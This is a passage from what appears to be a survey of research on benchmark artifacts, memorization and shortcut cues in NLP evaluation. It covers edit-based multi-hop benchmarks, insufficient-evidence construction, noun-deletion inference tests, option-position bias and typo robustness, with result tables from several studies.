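An edit can also introduce an artifact. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) investigated this for benchmarks that ask whether a set of passages contains every fact needed to answer a two-step question. Benchmark builders often create an incomplete set by taking a complete one and replacing a name that links two passages. A model could then answer correctly just by detecting that the text was edited.

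Take the HotpotQA question about the nature reserve that protects bonobos. As an illustration, the three versions in ChainCheck's design would look like this:

| Version | Passage on the reserve | Passage on the animal's former name | Enough to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bonobo | Bonobo | Yes |
| Edited, link intact | Okapi | Okapi | Yes |
| Edited, link broken | Bonobo | Okapi | No |

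The usual score is how often a system rates the original above the broken version. Han and colleagues add two measures. The *chain effect* is the share of cases in which the system rates the intact edited version above the broken one, minus 0.5. The *edit effect* is the share in which it rates the original above the intact edited version, minus 0.5. A system that responded only to the link would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of zero.

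Several systems, all based on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, were trained to separate original from broken sets in MuSiQue. The simplest, a classifier that reads one layer of the model's internal representations, had a usual score of 0.970. On the 324 examples suitable for all three versions, its chain effect was −0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. The edit effects of the trained systems ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. These systems had learned to treat an edited passage as a sign of missing evidence, even when the evidence was complete.

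On 2,276 new examples from HotpotQA, the edit effect was clearly larger than the chain effect for five of six trained systems. Part of this difference came from the design, because the intact version contains two edited passages and the broken version only one. Editing both passages in the broken version too made the two effects about equal for most of the trained systems, so these systems did respond to the broken link, but about as strongly to the editing.

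A further test shows how much the edits reveal. Han's group had Llama 3.1-8B rate each passage separately by how probable its wording was. This method had no information about the link, yet it typically scored 0.997 on 2,214 HotpotQA examples, while the eleven real systems scored between 0.732 and 0.998.

Han and colleagues then arranged the edits so that each altered passage appeared equally often in intact and broken sets. A system could no longer gain anything by judging passages separately, yet all eleven systems still preferred the intact sets, scoring 0.308 to 0.484 out of a possible 0.5. But a program that only checked whether the same name appeared in both passages scored the full 0.5. The systems therefore noticed mismatched names, but whether they followed the reasoning remains open. Han and colleagues recommend that any benchmark built by editing include edited examples whose correct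 answer has not changed.

### Examples with missing evidence

Adding unanswerable questions is another common repair, meant to make a model check that the passage supports its answer. In SQuAD 2.0, writers used negation so often in these questions that words such as "never" revealed they were unanswerable. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the problem in fact verification, where a model reads a claim and some evidence and chooses "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

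Qiu's group compared five ways to produce the insufficient evidence that such datasets need. They made versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differ only in this evidence. One version used a fixed placeholder, and the others used an unrelated passage, a sentence from a predictable position, a search result that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it, or an inconclusive sentence from a paper cited for the claim. They trained DeBERTa on each version and on mixtures of them, then tested it on 54 difficult examples in which two people had confirmed that the evidence was insufficient.

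| Insufficient evidence in training | Difficult examples recognized (%) |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.0 |
| Sentence from a predictable position | 0.0 |
| Unrelated passage | 21.6 |
| Inconclusive sentence from a cited paper | 67.9 |
| Similar search result | 69.1 |
| Mixture of the three easy kinds | 17.8 |
| Mixture of the two hard kinds | 77.0 |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5 |

On a test set with placeholders, the placeholder-trained model had a perfect F1 for the "not enough information" label. (F1 combines the share of these cases that the model found with the share of its "not enough information" verdicts that were right.) On the two hard kinds of case, its F1 was zero. The result was identical for three BERT-type models, each trained five times. The models had learned to spot the placeholder, and they answered "supported" or "refuted" when given any real text, however inconclusive.

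Mixing the constructions helped a great deal, but the mixture's scores still varied with the kind of evidence, and 54 examples are too few for fine comparisons. The five-way mixture included every construction in the test, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle a new one.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. Before fine-tuning, it recognized 96.3% of the difficult examples, partly because it overused "not enough information", which made up 45.3% of its verdicts on the test data when the correct share was 34.5%. It recognized 1.1% after fine-tuning with placeholders and 85.6% after fine-tuning on all five kinds. After training on all five, "not enough information" made up 34.3% of its verdicts.

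## Do large language models still rely on artifacts?

Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it avoids the kind of damage that placeholders did to Qwen2.5-7B, because the dataset's training questions never change the model's weights. But artifacts can still affect its answers. The model's general training text may have included the benchmark and its answers. A test question may contain a cue, such as "never", that the model already connects with one answer. The worked examples in a prompt can also have a pattern, such as B being the correct option in most of them.

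If a prompted model keeps its score after a perturbation, it may have understood the text, memorized the benchmark, or used a cue that the edit left in place. Any of these could explain GPT-3's small drops in score on RobuT.

### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the effects of memory from those of cues, using language inference rather than question answering. They deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from each premise and hypothesis, or shuffled the words, and then asked models for the label as usual. In earlier experiments of this kind, people had found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label. The main datasets were MultiNLI and ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. They prompted eight language models and compared them with fine-tuned BERT-type models.

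The systems started from different scores, so the researchers calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_pert and s_clean are the accuracies with and without the perturbation, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is one third for three labels. An R of 100 means the perturbation doesn't reduce accuracy, and an R of 0 means accuracy falls to chance.

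Removing words also pushes models toward a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of MultiNLI items the same label, compared with 52% on the intact text. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%. For OLMo 3 32B, corrected accuracy fell from 90.8% to 73.3%, or from 57.5 to 40.0 points above chance, so R is 70%.

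| System | MultiNLI, intact (%) | R without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
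| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70%. Shuffling the words produced an even larger difference between the datasets. Because such different systems show the same pattern, the cause is more likely the datasets than any one model.

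Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but this is weak evidence that reasoning removes the contrast between the two datasets. The test used only 400 items per task, so the MultiNLI figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, by a rough calculation. Grok also returns no label scores, so the researchers could not correct its answers for a preferred label. Without that correction, DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI would have been 22, below its corrected figure for ANLI, and its contrast would have disappeared too.

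### Memory of the benchmark or cues in the items?

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so models may have seen it in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in three ways:

- They hid a word and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen recovered 29% of the words in MultiNLI and 27–34% in the three rounds of ANLI.
- They measured how probable a model finds the rarest words of each item, since text seen in training should contain fewer surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI scored highest. Qwen showed no such pattern.
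- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, for exact sequences of 13 words. They found 72% of the premises in the first ANLI round, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses turned up in just 1–4% of cases in both datasets.

Removing nouns hurt performance much more on ANLI than on MultiNLI, the opposite of what would be expected if exposure during training made models robust. Performance also held up no better on items whose premises appeared in the training data than on the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, while chance alone would produce about four. However, the search could not detect paraphrased copies, and too few hypotheses appeared in the data to compare separately.

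Some evidence suggests that large language models use cues in the hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis labeled 54.3% of MultiNLI items correctly. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on those items than on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "never" and other function words, it lost more on those items than on the others. Three of the eight models showed both effects. But without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items solvable from the hypothesis, the opposite of what reliance on cues would predict.

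A set of 368 new items gives a more direct test. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen them. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MultiNLI and 148 with instructions to avoid that dataset's known cues. The other 52 items pair sentences from two versions of the same article. Volunteers labeled the items without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which the labels matched.

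| What remains of the text | R, MultiNLI style | R, without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models kept more on the MultiNLI-style items when the nouns were missing, and all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs kept more on the cue-free items. Memory cannot explain either result. The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all answered the same few hundred items, and DeepSeek's difference without nouns was only 53 against 49. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had a single annotator. But length and difficulty do not easily explain why the result reverses depending on which words remain.

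With the text intact, the models labeled 93–98% of the cue-free items correctly, so they can draw these inferences without the known cues, though they can also exploit the cues when most of the other text is removed. MultiNLI cannot be used to determine whether a model is drawing the inference or exploiting the cues.

### When the model already knows the answer

For question answering, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with evidence passages. They damaged the passages but left the questions unchanged. Scores are again shares of above-chance performance, here measured by AUC, which does not depend on how readily a model answers "yes".

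| Model | BioASQ, no passage | BioASQ, passage without nouns | BioASQ, only nouns and verbs | MultiNLI, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 97 | 95 | 26 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77 | 94 | 89 | 51 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 | 88 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 98 | 92 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 98 | 96 | 29 |

The models did almost as well without the evidence. The wording of the questions doesn't seem to have given the answers away, because a classifier trained on the questions scored 64.5% on recent test questions, slightly less than the 64.9% for always giving the more common answer. Removing the function words lowered the models' scores only a little, unlike on MultiNLI. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biomedical facts.

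The models showed no sign of having memorized BioASQ itself. On a related set of short-answer factual questions, asked without evidence, they did about as well on questions written after their training as on older ones. The table covers yes-or-no questions, and there were too few of these per year to repeat the check.

Knowing the subject is different from using an artifact, and users often want a model to have that knowledge. But it makes BioASQ a poor test of reading, since a stable score after an edit to the passage may only mean that the model didn't rely on the passage.

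### Misleading passages since GPT-4

The best evidence that prompted models can be misled by the old reading-comprehension shortcuts comes from *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023), which used GPT-4 to rewrite passages from SQuAD and NewsQA to mislead GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote a false statement resembling the question, sometimes lengthened it, and tried it at the start and the end of the passage. It then put more words between the true answer and the nearest word shared with the question, and reworded the surrounding text to repeat less of the question. At most steps, the procedure kept the version that misled GPT-3.5 most. A manual check left 490 of 600 examples, which make up the ShortcutQA dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

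| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-3.5's losses exaggerate its weakness, since the program selected edits that made it answer incorrectly. GPT-4's losses are stronger evidence because it wrote the edits itself and still answered incorrectly on some of them. As a control, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the SQuAD passages and rephrase the answer sentence without targeting any shortcut. GPT-4's F1 then fell to 79.2, so nearly half of its 17.6-point loss could come from rewriting in general.

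Misleading text still sharply lowers the scores of some newer models, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop on MuSiQue showed. Gemini reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not reliably prevent these losses. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined as models reasoned longer about noisy inputs, although harder questions may also make a model reason longer. They also rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for identifying the useful information as well as for answering correctly. Its average over eleven benchmarks with misleading text rose from 24.6 to 33.4, but its score on MuSiQue rose only from 17.5% to 20.5%.

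The position of the misleading sentence matters too. *EXCISE* (2026) reports that all nine models tested on medical exam questions were least accurate when the distracting sentence came at the end of the case description. Their accuracy was 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than with the same sentence at the beginning or in the middle. ADDSENT also put its false sentences at the end of the passage. A model may give the end extra weight because the question usually follows, so this result alone isn't evidence of an artifact in a particular dataset.

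### Option order and examples in the prompt

Researchers can measure a model's preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests by moving the correct option. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with MMLU exam questions in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placing every correct answer first, then second, and so on. The table gives the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step.

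| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The five worked examples made the smallest model's preference far stronger, more than doubled the gap for Qwen3-30B, and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a preference it had barely shown before. For the other models, the gap narrowed by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in these standard examples may be unevenly distributed. If so, the prompt itself contains a small artifact, which a model can pick up without any change to its weights. They did not repeat the test with balanced examples, which would show whether this explanation is right.

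In other respects, five examples influence a model much less than a training set does. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the OLMo models either five ordinary inference examples or five with the nouns removed. The two kinds of example worked equally well on noun-free MultiNLI items. By contrast, fine-tuning RoBERTa on noun-free data raised its accuracy on such items from 72.8% to 77.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to order and that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune. The first claim holds only loosely, since DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-235B had wider gaps without examples than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Language also matters, as GPT-5.2's gap with step-by-step prompting was 20.8 points in Chinese. The evidence on extended reasoning in this test comes from two DeepSeek models.

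The same researchers moved the relevant text among 20 documents, which is closer to reading comprehension. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the others. With 500 questions per language, chance could produce much of a two-point gap. Position seems to matter little for these models when the other documents are not written to mislead.

Individual answers can be unstable even when the average gap is small, as with shuffled tables. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) counted how often individual answers changed when they reordered the options. When they added reasoning to the prompt, a Llama model's preference for particular positions on MMLU fell sharply, but its answers changed about as often as before. The near-immunity Li's group observed may therefore apply to total scores but not to single questions.

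### Typos and rewording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that a careful reader would hardly notice. It alters six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, with typos and odd spacing, extra symbols around the prompt, irrelevant additions such as emotional phrases, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

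| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure reports the worst result among several versions, so it overstates the effect of an ordinary typo. The small losses from paraphrasing are more encouraging than the "how many" failures in RobuT, but GPT-4o may have turned the questions into standard phrasing that other models handle easily. GPT-5 might also lose less with more reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average loss from three damaging word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

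To estimate how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of its results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part measures how correctness varies across wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two of the four. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so wording accounts for two thirds. In the tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers.

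A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That is a good reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the models rely on artifacts, because a typo removes no clue to the answer and the test measures oversensitivity, not overstability. The benchmarks also include no extractive reading dataset.

### Memory of facts and memory of tests

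A correct answer without the passage does not prove that a model has memorized the benchmark, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *LastingBench* that GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions with no passage, and they call this knowledge leakage. But both datasets ask about facts in Wikipedia, and as with BioASQ, a model can know a fact without having seen the question.

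Changing the facts is a better test. Fang's group rewrote the key passages so that the correct answer changed, which lowered GPT-4o's exact match on HotpotQA from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from about 72% to 42%. The drop suggests that the models partly relied on what they already knew, but it doesn't show where they learned it. Some of the drop may also come from the rewriting, since the unchanged passages could contradict the new facts. On MuSiQue, a small Qwen model improved from 23% to 33% after the same rewriting, and losing the benefit of prior knowledge does not explain that increase.

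*MemoReason* (2026) adds a control by replacing the names and numbers in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. This difference suggests that known facts interfere when they conflict with the text. If unfamiliar names were the main difficulty, scores should have fallen as much on both kinds of question.

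The conflict is sometimes small. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true and false data. The texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the rater was the language model that agreed best with human judges. With another rater, the difference was three to four times as large.

A model that answers from memory can also appear to have read the passage. In Wu and colleagues' test with updated Wikipedia passages, a model that remembered the original article could answer without using the new text. They acknowledge that such contamination may have affected their results.

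In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tested whether models rely on memory by replacing the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", so that recalling the original answer was no longer enough. They did this with MMLU and with Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives accuracy on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, replaced (%) | Private exam, original (%) | Private exam, replaced (%) |
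|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Averaged over all models, the relative loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The larger loss on MMLU may reflect memorization of the benchmark, although the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. The loss was nearly as large on the private exam, which the models cannot have memorized.

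GPT-3.5's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct. A model could learn this from exam papers in its general training text, just as a model fine-tuned on RACE can learn that "all of the above" is usually correct. It would then have learned an artifact of exam writing in general, without fine-tuning on any one dataset. The new option also makes the question harder for anyone, because they have to reject all the others.

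### Telling the three explanations apart

Understanding, memory and cues lead to different predictions once researchers change something other than the surface of the text.

| Test | Understanding | Memory of the benchmark | A surviving cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the old style | Score stays high | Score falls | Score stays high |
| New questions without the cue | Score stays high | Score falls | Score falls |
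| Old questions with the cue removed and the meaning intact | Score stays high | Score may stay high | Score falls |
| Passage edited so that the answer changes | New answer | Old answer | Old answer, if the cue is still there |
| Passage removed | Score falls, unless the model knows the subject | Score stays high | Score stays high if the cue is elsewhere |

A model can rely on understanding, cues or memory for different questions, or combine them on one. For inference, results on the new items suggest that models rely on understanding when the text is intact and on cues when the nouns are missing. For reading comprehension, the results suggest that models read the passage but also use prior knowledge, and that misleading sentences can affect their answers, all to degrees that vary by model and dataset. None of these studies included new reading-comprehension questions written both with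 and without a known artifact, so the clearest evidence separating cues from memory still comes from inference.
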